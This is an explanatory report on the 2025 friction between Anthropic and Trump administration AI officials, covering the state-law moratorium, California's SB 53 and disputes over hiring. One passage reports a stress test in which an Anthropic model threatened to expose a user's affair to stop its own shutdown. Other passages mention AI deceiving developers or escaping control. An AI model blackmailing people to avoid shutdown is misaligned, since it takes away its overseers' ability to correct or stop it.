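# Tensions between Anthropic and the Trump White House before October 2025

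## Who were the two sides, and how did they stand with each other in 2025?

Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Between January and September 2025 it fell out with the officials who ran AI policy in President Donald Trump's White House. They disagreed over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, over the company's hiring of people who had worked for President Joe Biden, and over its refusal to let law enforcement agencies use Claude for domestic surveillance. Over the same period Anthropic was selling Claude to the federal government, and in July it won a Pentagon contract.

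### The people

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2020. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) says he left because of worries about safety. The article summarizes a Wall Street Journal profile of Amodei from September 18, 2025, and much of what other outlets have written about him and Trump draws on the same profile. Jack Clark, another co-founder, was Anthropic's head of policy in 2025. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes him as British and a former technology journalist. Clark has written that he is "deeply afraid" of where AI is heading, and that people are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine."

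Anthropic is also a fast-growing business, which investors valued at $183 billion in early September 2025. Axios' *New AI battle* asked whether a company can preach fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. It raised a similar question about the White House team, whose members came from wealthy parts of Silicon Valley and were accusing others of self-interest.

The best known of that team was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host from the circle of early PayPal figures. Trump picked him in December 2024 as special adviser on AI and crypto, a job informally called AI czar, which he has since left. Sriram Krishnan advised the White House on AI policy. Kahn (2026) notes in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* that both men had worked for Elon Musk at Twitter. Some of the new officials had distrusted the big AI labs before taking office.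 Sacks had warned on his podcast of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by backing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. JD Vance, then a senator, said at a July 2024 hearing that early overregulation would "entrench the tech incumbents."

### The administration's AI program

Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on returning to office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), dated January 23, made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It directed three officials, including Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The same three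 officials had 180 days to produce an action plan for the new policy.

The administration published the AI Action Plan on July 23. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the first pillar, the most relevant here, the administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," whether by the states or by Washington, according to the online copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It told agencies with AI funding to award to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where state rules might make the money less effective. It also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not say which laws those would be.

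The plan gives equal weight to getting AI into use quickly. It says the main obstacle is now slow adoption, especially in large organizations and fields like healthcare, rather than the technology. It calls for a "try-first" culture and proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can quickly deploy and test AI tools under a regulator's supervision.

Other passages could almost have come from Anthropic. The administration conceded that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes advanced AI hard to trust in defense work, where lives are at stake. It called for a research program on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and on controlling AI systems, and for better ways to test them.

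### Where the outlooks differed

Both sides wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and both said they preferred one federal standard to fifty state ones. They disagreed about what was most likely to go wrong.

Sacks and his colleagues saw losing the AI race as the great danger. "The United States must win the AI race," Sacks said when the plan came out, in a statement that the law firm Katten reprinted. He also spoke of putting American workers at the center and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI," so he did not treat the technology as harmless. But in their view, rules written before anyone knows which harms are real slow the country down, and it can't make up the lost time. Axios summed up his approach as unwinding federal safety work and letting the companies "cook." Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported in December that the administration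 saw Anthropic as a drag on America's lead.

Amodei thought AI could soon do enormous damage. In 2025 he predicted that it could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to a Big Technology profile. In March he recommended classified channels through which AI companies and the government could discuss the risks of powerful models. He also wanted the largest developers to publish how they test their models and guard against harm. He therefore opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of most AI laws, which was part of Trump's tax and budget bill (the One Big Beautiful Bill). For the same reason, his company later backed SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure.

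Whether states should wait for Congress to write a single national rule depends largely on how soon dangerous AI capabilities will arrive. If they are many years away, waiting would do little harm, and a rush of state laws could do real harm. Amodei believed they were close. "AI is moving so fast that we can't wait for Congress to act," he wrote in October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025).

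Anthropic and the White House both wanted to preserve America's lead over China, but they favored opposite policies, and each thought the other's would help Beijing. Amodei argued that selling advanced American chips to China threatened that lead, while a state law covering only the largest companies did not. He urged stricter export controls and criticized the administration's handling of them, according to Fortune (2025).

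### Political distance

Amodei had also opposed Trump in at least two Facebook posts. The fullest account of them is in *DOD Awards Massive AI Contract*, published by the conservative news site The Daily Wire in late July 2025. In a 2018 post, Amodei called Trump "a serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law," said Trump gave important jobs to "idiots," and urged people to "vote against this clown." In a second post, before the 2024 election, he endorsed Kamala Harris as "the steadier hand," but added that he was not speaking for Anthropic and would look for areas of agreement with whoever won.

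Amodei's phrase "feudal warlord" stuck, but accounts conflict about when he wrote it. Kahn places it in the 2024 post for Harris, which Amodei has since deleted. The Daily Wire places it in the 2018 post and quotes more of the passage. Amodei wrote that a "feudal warlord lens" explained a lot about how Trump operated, since Trump saw the attorney general as someone whose job was to protect him personally. The passage's present tense fits 2018 better, because Trump had an attorney general then and held no office in autumn 2024. Amodei may also have used the phrase twice. If The Daily Wire is right, he made the remark as a private citizen, before Anthropic existed.

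Dario Amodei had also donated to Democrats. In federal records, the Daily Wire counted $37,800 to Biden, $20,700 to Hillary Clinton and $47,750 to the Democratic National Committee. Daniela Amodei gave to Harris's campaign. Other technology chiefs were repairing their relations with Trump by then. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Trump had once threatened with prison, gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. Dario Amodei told the Journal that Anthropic's aims had nothing to do with "woke" or opposition to it.

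Early in 2025 Trump took punitive action against law firms he disliked, and others settled with him to avoid being next. Skadden was one of the firms that settled, and ABA Journal's *Second, third associate quit Skadden after firm reaches settlement* recounts that some of its lawyers resigned over the deal. Kahn writes that in March 2025 Anthropic pulled its legal work from Skadden and from Latham & Watkins, another firm that settled. Fudzilla's *Anthropic at odds with Trump's AI Tsar* (2025), a jokey second-hand retelling of the Journal profile, agrees that Anthropic had dropped Skadden but says it was still "distancing" itself from Latham as of September. Both report that Amodei would not work with firms that were giving in to what he saw as an assault on the rule of law, which was also his complaint about Trump in 2018. Unlike the Facebook posts, this was a company decision, made while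 Trump was in office.

### Cooperation

Sacks later said that Anthropic had positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration," according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). The word "consistently" is hard to reconcile with the events of summer 2025.

On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with leading AI companies. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million, and the company said it would use the award to build prototypes of advanced AI for national security. In October Amodei called it a "two-year, $200 million agreement" without saying that $200 million was the maximum. The Daily Wire put the opening award at $2 million. Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI got contracts with the same maximum (The Washington Times, 2025). The award suggests that the quarrel had not yet lost Anthropic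 government business, but it is weaker evidence that anyone in the administration liked the company.

Anthropic offered agencies a year of Claude for $1 through the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. FedScoop reported that dozens of agencies were interested, and that OpenAI and Google had struck similar deals. Claude was also running on classified networks through the defense contractor Palantir.

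Amodei also met Trump that month, at an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) dates to July. Amodei said they had "a good conversation about US leadership in AI," and his is the only account. When the Action Plan came out a week or so later, Anthropic spoke of "alignment" between the plan and its own goals and said it looked forward to helping carry it out. But it made its praise conditional on "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and on strong export controls, which were already a point of dispute.

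### The White House dinner of September 4

Trump hosted a dinner for technology leaders on September 4, 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, and Sacks attended, but Amodei did not. Accounts of the feud now regularly cite his absence as a sign of it, but there is little evidence of why he wasn't there.

Only Kahn, writing in June 2026, says outright that Amodei "was not invited," and he does not say how he knows. He adds that Trump left Amodei off the list of technology chiefs he took on his state visit to Britain in September 2025. Fudzilla says Amodei "stayed in California," which suggests a choice but would also be true if he had not been invited. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* calls him "notably absent" without giving a reason. Axios wrote of Amodei "ceding that ground" to rivals by missing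 White House technology events, which also suggests a choice but does not claim that he declined an invitation.

Reporters covering the dinner don't seem to have noticed. Smith (2025), in *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump’s high-profile tech dinner*, lists everyone at the table and names two people who were missing, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Sherwood News' *An interactive who’s-who of the tech execs at Trump’s White House dinner* names the same two. Musk said he was invited but couldn't come. Huang was on good terms with Trump and tends to skip such occasions, so missing the dinner did not by itself mean a quarrel.

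Amodei was most likely not invited to the dinner, and there is no account of him declining an invitation. Anthropic was not entirely shut out of the White House, though. Its head of external affairs attended an AI Education Task Force event there, quite possibly the one Melania Trump hosted earlier on the day of the dinner.

### Main events, January to September 2025

- January 23: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on AI "dominance."
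- March or later: Anthropic starts pulling legal work from firms that settled with Trump.
- June: Amodei publishes an article against the moratorium, calling it "too blunt."
- July 1: The Senate votes 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill.
- July 14: The Pentagon announces contracts with Anthropic and three rivals.
- Mid-July: Amodei talks with Trump in Pennsylvania.
- July 23: The administration publishes the AI Action Plan, and Anthropic welcomes it.
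- August: Anthropic offers Claude to federal agencies for $1.
- September 4: Trump hosts technology leaders at the White House without Amodei.
- Mid-September: The news site Semafor reports on Anthropic's refusal to allow surveillance uses of Claude.
- September 18: The Wall Street Journal publishes its profile of Amodei.
- September 29: California's governor signs SB 53.

On October 14, Sacks replied to a post by Clark by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that day. The accusation turned nine months of friction into an open quarrel.

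## Why did Anthropic oppose the ten-year freeze on state AI laws and then back California's SB 53?

Anthropic gave much the same reason for both decisions. It wanted one national rule on AI safety, but until Congress wrote one, it preferred state rules to none.

### The House version

The moratorium took up a couple of pages in a budget bill of more than a thousand. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), by an advocacy group that opposed the measure, reprints the text that the House passed on May 22, 2025. Under that text, no state, city or county could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce for ten years. The last category extended the freeze well beyond chatbots, to include software that uses ordinary statistics to produce a score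 or recommendation that strongly influences a human decision.

The freeze would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, circulated a list of laws at risk. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) included Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and Utah's rule that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI.

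The proposed freeze exempted two kinds of state law. A state could enforce a law meant to make AI easier to deploy, such as by speeding up permits, as long as the law put no requirements on AI that comparable software didn't also face. It could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the House added this second exemption shortly before the floor vote. Cantwell read the exemption to mean that a state could still prosecute someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake, but the victim could not sue under a state deepfake law.

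### Why it was in a budget bill

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule lets any senator object to a provision that isn't really about money. The House had paired the freeze with $500 million for upgrading federal computer systems with AI. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, defending the freeze as "a necessary term and condition" of that spending.

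Opposing the freeze was also politically risky because it was part of the package that contained Trump's tax cuts. The House passed that package by a single vote, 215 to 214, and anyone who fought the freeze risked appearing to oppose the whole bill.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to satisfy the Byrd Rule. His version, released on June 5, turned the ban into a condition on $500 million of new federal broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version. But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

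At the end of June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and country musicians from AI abuses. It would have cut the freeze to five years and exempted some state laws on those subjects if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn backed out about a day later, saying that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Cantwell then moved to delete the provision, and before dawn on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

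That margin makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal collapsed. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes him as saying that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement." Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, a children's advocate who opposed the freeze, also thought it had looked able to survive only hours earlier.

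### Anthropic's campaign against it

Anthropic's lobbying became public on May 30, when Albergotti (2025) reported in the Semafor article *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company had been urging members of Congress "to vote against" a bill preempting state AI laws. He cited two unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment. He also wrote that White House staff were annoyed about the lobbying and the company's hiring of former Biden officials.

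Six days later Amodei made the case under his own name in The New York Times. He described a stress test in which an Anthropic model threatened to expose a user's affair unless the user gave up plans to shut it down. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the test "very contrived." Amodei's main argument was that ten years was far too long to block state AI laws, because he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop." The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* reprints the passage.

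Amodei also proposed an alternative, which CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarizes. Congress would require developers of the most capable models to publish how they test them, reduce the risks and decide to release them. Until then, states could pass narrow disclosure rules, which the federal law would later override. He accepted preemption in principle but objected to wiping out state rules before there was anything to replace them.

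Anthropic's lobbying spending jumped at about the same time, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $910,000 in the second, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). OpenAI's for-profit arm spent $620,000 that quarter, and Meta spent $5.8 million. The moratorium probably explains only part of Anthropic's increase, because the company was also lobbying on export controls. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* shows that Anthropic's spending had been climbing since late 2023.

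In October, Amodei described the campaign more mildly than Semafor had, writing that Anthropic had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" in the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium was in fact part of the text that the House passed. *Lobbying Report* (2025), a disclosure that Anthropic's lobbyist Rachel Appleton signed on August 1, fits his account a little better. The only part of the bill it lists is the "provisions related to artificial intelligence." But lobbyists have to disclose only the subjects they raised, so the form can't show what Anthropic asked anyone to do.

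Both accounts could be true. On May 14, a House committee rejected an attempt to remove the freeze, and after that a House member could stop it only by voting against the entire package. Asking members to do that would have endangered Trump's tax cuts even if Anthropic cared only about AI. Senators could instead delete the freeze and keep the rest of the package, as most Republican senators did. Albergotti did not specify when or in which chamber the lobbying took place, details that would settle how far Anthropic went.

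### What SB 53 requires

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a tougher AI safety bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, relies mainly on disclosure.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

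| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
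| Provide an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers | No | Yes |
| Civil fines of up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure rules | No | Yes |

The frameworks concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies write their own frameworks, which the state can then enforce. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The whistleblower rules protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

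SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting incidents. Most qualifying incidents involve death or injury, but they also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that earlier drafts had a lower bar and that lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits. Singer is not a neutral observer, because he was a lead writer of the expert report that SB 53 drew on.

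### Who backed SB 53, and who didn't

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last major amendments. It repeated that it would rather have a federal law but could not wait for one. It preferred SB 53 to the vetoed bill because SB 53 avoided detailed technical mandates. Anthropic and other leading labs already published safety policies voluntarily, but Anthropic argued that each would be tempted to disclose less as competition increased, and that a legal duty would remove the advantage of disclosing less.

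Anthropic had three reservations about SB 53, all of them reasons to make the law stronger. It thought that the computing threshold could miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

Much of the organized tech industry opposed the bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the opponents. It also includes a letter in which the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and predicted heavy paperwork for startups. The group was criticizing an earlier draft with a different threshold, however, so its point about startups doesn't apply well to the final law.

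None of Anthropic's main rivals appears by name among the bill's supporters or opponents. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in July that two of them, Google and OpenAI, wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation."

### What the moratorium would have done to SB 53

California could not have enforced the main provisions of SB 53 until July 2035 if the House version of the moratorium had become law when Trump signed the budget bill on July 4, 2025. Newsom could still have signed SB 53 that September.

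The freeze would have covered SB 53, which regulates AI models and didn't qualify for either exemption. The law doesn't make AI easier to deploy, it adds paperwork that comparable software doesn't face, and its penalties are civil rather than criminal. Under the freeze, California's attorney general could not have sued a company for hiding a safety incident or breaking its own framework. Companies could still have published their policies voluntarily, but they could have stopped at any time.

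It is less clear whether the freeze would have blocked the whistleblower rules, because they belong to California's labor code and a court might have treated them as employment law. The plan for a public computing cluster would have survived, since it restricts nobody. California could also have kept the reporting duty by making violations a crime, so the exemption for criminal penalties would have given states a reason to write harsher laws.

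Under Cruz's broadband version, California could have enforced all of SB 53 by giving up its share of the new money.

### The White House case against state laws

Krishnan, the White House adviser, told a Politico summit on September 16 that "we don't want California to set the rules for AI," partly because "we are in a race with China." SB 53 was then waiting for Newsom's signature. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that he also compared AI to the internet of the 1990s, which heavy-handed rules might have stifled. But he saw a role for government in some areas, such as testing standards.

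Republicans in Congress put more weight on the patchwork of state laws. They argued that companies might be able to handle any one state's law but not fifty different ones, and that small companies without large legal departments would struggle most. Representative Laurel Lee made that point in committee in May. Sacks made it again in December, saying that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hard on startups (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California*, 2025).

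These two complaints don't fit together very well. In The Hill's *California AI efforts run up against GOP's hands-off approach*, an analyst said companies might simply follow California's rules everywhere. If they did, the patchwork would largely disappear for what SB 53 covers. The remaining objection, which is reasonable but different, would be that one state was deciding for the whole country.

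SB 53 puts little burden on startups. A company that builds an app on someone else's model generally has no duties under it. A startup that trains its own frontier model has some, so Amodei was slightly wrong when he wrote that the law applied only to "the very largest AI companies." But Wiener's office estimated that training on this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that can spend that much can easily afford to publish a web page with the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

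The patchwork argument is much stronger against state laws other than SB 53. Colorado's law covers businesses that use high-risk AI systems as well as those that build them. In December, Sacks called it "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California at all. By opposing the moratorium, Anthropic was also helping to preserve Colorado's law and dozens of others it had not endorsed.

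### The regulatory capture charge

Critics were accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture months before Sacks made the charge famous. In June, *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in a libertarian magazine, argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got the policies he wanted. It quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said the leading state proposals went far beyond transparency and included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. Mittelsteadt thought fifty state transparency laws would also be a burden, but he considered a national one "absolutely the way to go," which was also Amodei's first choice.

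Sacks went further in October and called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." It is hard to believe that Anthropic was principally responsible. States had already enacted about a hundred AI laws in 2024, by Semafor's count, and Republican governors and attorneys general had their own reasons to defend them. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it late.

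Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He wrote that hurting startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic used SB 53 to crush small rivals. Amodei's reply also confirms that Anthropic helped shape a law it would have to obey.

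A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. SB 53 required little new work from Anthropic, which already did most of what the law requires, while a large competitor that disclosed less would have to disclose more. Anthropic said as much when it spoke of a "level playing field." Anthropic could benefit from the law and also sincerely believe in it, and the public record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

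Critics could also say that disclosure was only the first step, and Amodei has since agreed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that the risks had been too unclear in 2025 to regulate more tightly. He now wanted mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

### Was a federal standard on offer?

Amodei was right that the freeze came without a federal alternative. Neither the House moratorium nor the Senate's version contained one. Obernolte said he hoped Congress would write a national framework before the ten years were up, and Cruz promised a broader AI bill, but companies and states could not rely on either.

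On September 16, the day of Krishnan's speech, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) proposed a national framework, a federal plan and a temporary freeze on certain state laws. It was the closest thing to an offer from Washington, but SB 53 was already on its way to becoming law. Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *'Californication' of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) described Republicans as still "weighing" what to do. SB 53 left room for federal action because it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let companies meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard.

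Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried that November to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). When that failed, Trump issued an executive order in December that called for the Justice Department to sue states over their AI rules, Insurance Journal reported. By April 2026, federal safeguards were stalled in Congress, and White House officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon their AI bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

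## Why did Anthropic's hires anger the White House, and what had Sacks said by September 2025?

Anthropic hired several people who had shaped the Biden AI policies that Trump was dismantling. Officials in the new White House resented the hires, and by the end of May 2025 David Sacks, the AI czar, was publicly attacking the company over them.

### The Biden officials

Elizabeth Kelly was the founding director of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced AI models under Biden. She joined Anthropic in March 2025 and became its head of beneficial deployments, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Tarun Chhabra coordinated policy on technology and national security at Biden's National Security Council.

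Ben Buchanan had been Biden's special adviser on AI and a main architect of the diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips each country could import. Kahn counts him among Anthropic's hires, but he was an outside adviser, not an employee.

On May 30, Albergotti reported that officials at a recent White House meeting had complained about Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium and about its hiring of former Biden staff, including Kelly and Chhabra. He cited one anonymous source and did not say when the meeting took place or who spoke. No other outlet seems to have confirmed his account.

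The resentment is better documented. Two people told the technology news site The Information that the hires had aggravated Trump officials working on AI. Sacks also complained about Kelly and Chhabra by name on a podcast released the day after Albergotti's story.

### The Gulf chip deal and the job forecast

Buchanan's role mattered because of a deal the Trump administration had just made in the Gulf. The diffusion rule had restricted chip sales there. Trump's officials reversed that policy and agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. In return, Gulf money would go into American AI, including new data centers. Officials also argued that the deal would draw both countries closer to the United States and crowd out China.

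Buchanan opposed the deal, according to Albergotti's source. His opposition is unsurprising, since he had helped write the rule the deal overturned, and there is no evidence that he was acting for Anthropic. Jack Clark, the company's policy chief, was more guarded about the deal at a conference that month. He compared AI data centers to factories that could produce "both cars and tanks." He didn't reject building them in the Gulf, but he wanted security examined very carefully in countries that had not been close to the United States before.

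Chip exports concerned Anthropic as well as Buchanan. The company's lobbying on export controls that summer included the diffusion rule, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying.

Amodei's warning about job losses had also annoyed White House staff, Albergotti reported. In late May Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop sugarcoating what was coming. Albergotti explained in a 2026 column for Semafor that some officials thought Amodei was stoking fear of a technology he could have presented as a source of economic growth.

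### Did Anthropic hire from both parties?

In October, Amodei answered the complaint about hiring. He wrote that every major AI company employed policy experts from both parties and that Anthropic had "hired Republicans and Democrats alike." He also pointed to an advisory council that included senior former Trump officials.

Lobbying records support his basic point. By September 2025 the company's policy staff included at least two Republicans, Mary Croghan and Jared Powell. Information about the earlier jobs listed here comes mostly from Legilist, a database of lobbying disclosures, and the Washington Examiner.

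| Person | Earlier posts | Role at Anthropic in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Heck | Obama administration; National Security Council in Trump's first term | Head of government relations from mid-2025 |
| Rachel Appleton | Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee; Biden's Justice Department | Lobbyist |
| Benjamin Merkel | Aide to Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat; Biden White House | Legislative analyst |
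| Mary Croghan | Trump White House and housing department; Republican staff in the House | Lobbyist |
| Jared Powell | Chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican | Lobbyist |

Albergotti had mistakenly listed Merkel among the staff who had worked for Republicans. In a lobbying disclosure, Anthropic (2026) reported that Merkel worked for Murray from 2012 to 2024 and then as Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. So Anthropic had employed one more Biden official and one fewer Republican than Albergotti thought.

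Some of Anthropic's best-known Republicans joined after the period this report covers. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined the board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Anthony Cimino, a former Republican committee aide who now runs federal affairs, first appears as a lobbyist in the 2026 disclosure.

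The Information reported that in June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. After more internal discussion, it dropped that candidate and promoted Heck. Clark later said the company was bringing in someone to work under Heck as its main contact in Washington, but he wouldn't say which party the person came from.

Amodei's answer was accurate, but it didn't really address the complaint. The White House objected to what Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan had done in government, and neither Croghan nor Powell had held a similarly important job in AI policy.

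### What Sacks said on May 31

Sacks made his longest attack in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an episode of All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. An automatic transcript numbers the speakers instead of naming them, but one of them answers to "David Sacks" and "czar," and The Daily Beast attributes two of that speaker's remarks to Sacks, so the identification is fairly safe.

Sacks described a "very tightly wound network" of Anthropic, former Biden officials and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded Open Philanthropy, which gave money to many AI safety groups. Holden Karnofsky, who set it up for him, is married to Daniela Amodei. Kelly and Chhabra, both former Biden officials, had joined Anthropic.

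Sacks said the network's goal was "global AI governance," meaning national and then international control over AI and the computing power behind it. He saw Biden's executive order and the diffusion rule as steps toward that goal. He thought the people who wrote the rule were really motivated by fear of AI spreading, and posed as China hawks because Republicans would not accept that motive. In his view, their policy helped China by pushing the Gulf states toward it. "They're obviously Trump haters," he said, and they needed to be "Loomered," a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist known for pressing Trump to fire officials she considers disloyal.

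Several of these links were real, and reporters later found more. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior Biden adviser, used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

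But people can know each other, and even agree, without following a common plan, and Sacks's evidence for one was thin. He told listeners to do a quick search for "global compute governance," listed what the search turns up, and said it sounded like Biden's policies. He didn't cite anything in which Anthropic had proposed global compute governance.

Sacks was less dismissive of Anthropic's sincerity than he later became. When his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that its safety warnings tended to coincide with fundraising, Sacks replied, according to the transcript, "I think they believe it all the time," though he allowed that the company might time its press releases. He also accepted that AI could one day escape human control, but thought this less likely than China winning the AI race, which he put at perhaps 30 percent. His October charge of "fear-mongering" is hard to reconcile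 with his earlier view that the company believed its own warnings.

Amodei had predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear over one to five years. Sacks attacked the idea that half of all white-collar jobs would disappear within two years, a forecast Amodei hadn't made.

Sacks's better argument was that most jobs combine different tasks. A salesperson talks to customers but also negotiates contracts, follows up after the sale and passes on feedback, so AI could take over parts of the job without eliminating it. He thought that AI powerful enough to put 10 to 20 percent of knowledge workers out of work would also have to produce unprecedented economic growth. He said the government would have to respond if mass job losses came, but he called acting beforehand a "total power grab."

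Amodei told Big Technology that he had wanted to make such points more forcefully as powerful systems got closer.

### From June to September

Around the time of the podcast, Sacks also warned Republicans on X about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex," a phrase from an article the hosts had discussed. After Barack Obama shared claims about AI and job losses, Sacks called this "part of an influence operation" funded by effective altruist billionaires, and told Republicans that anyone who repeated such claims uncritically might be falling for it.

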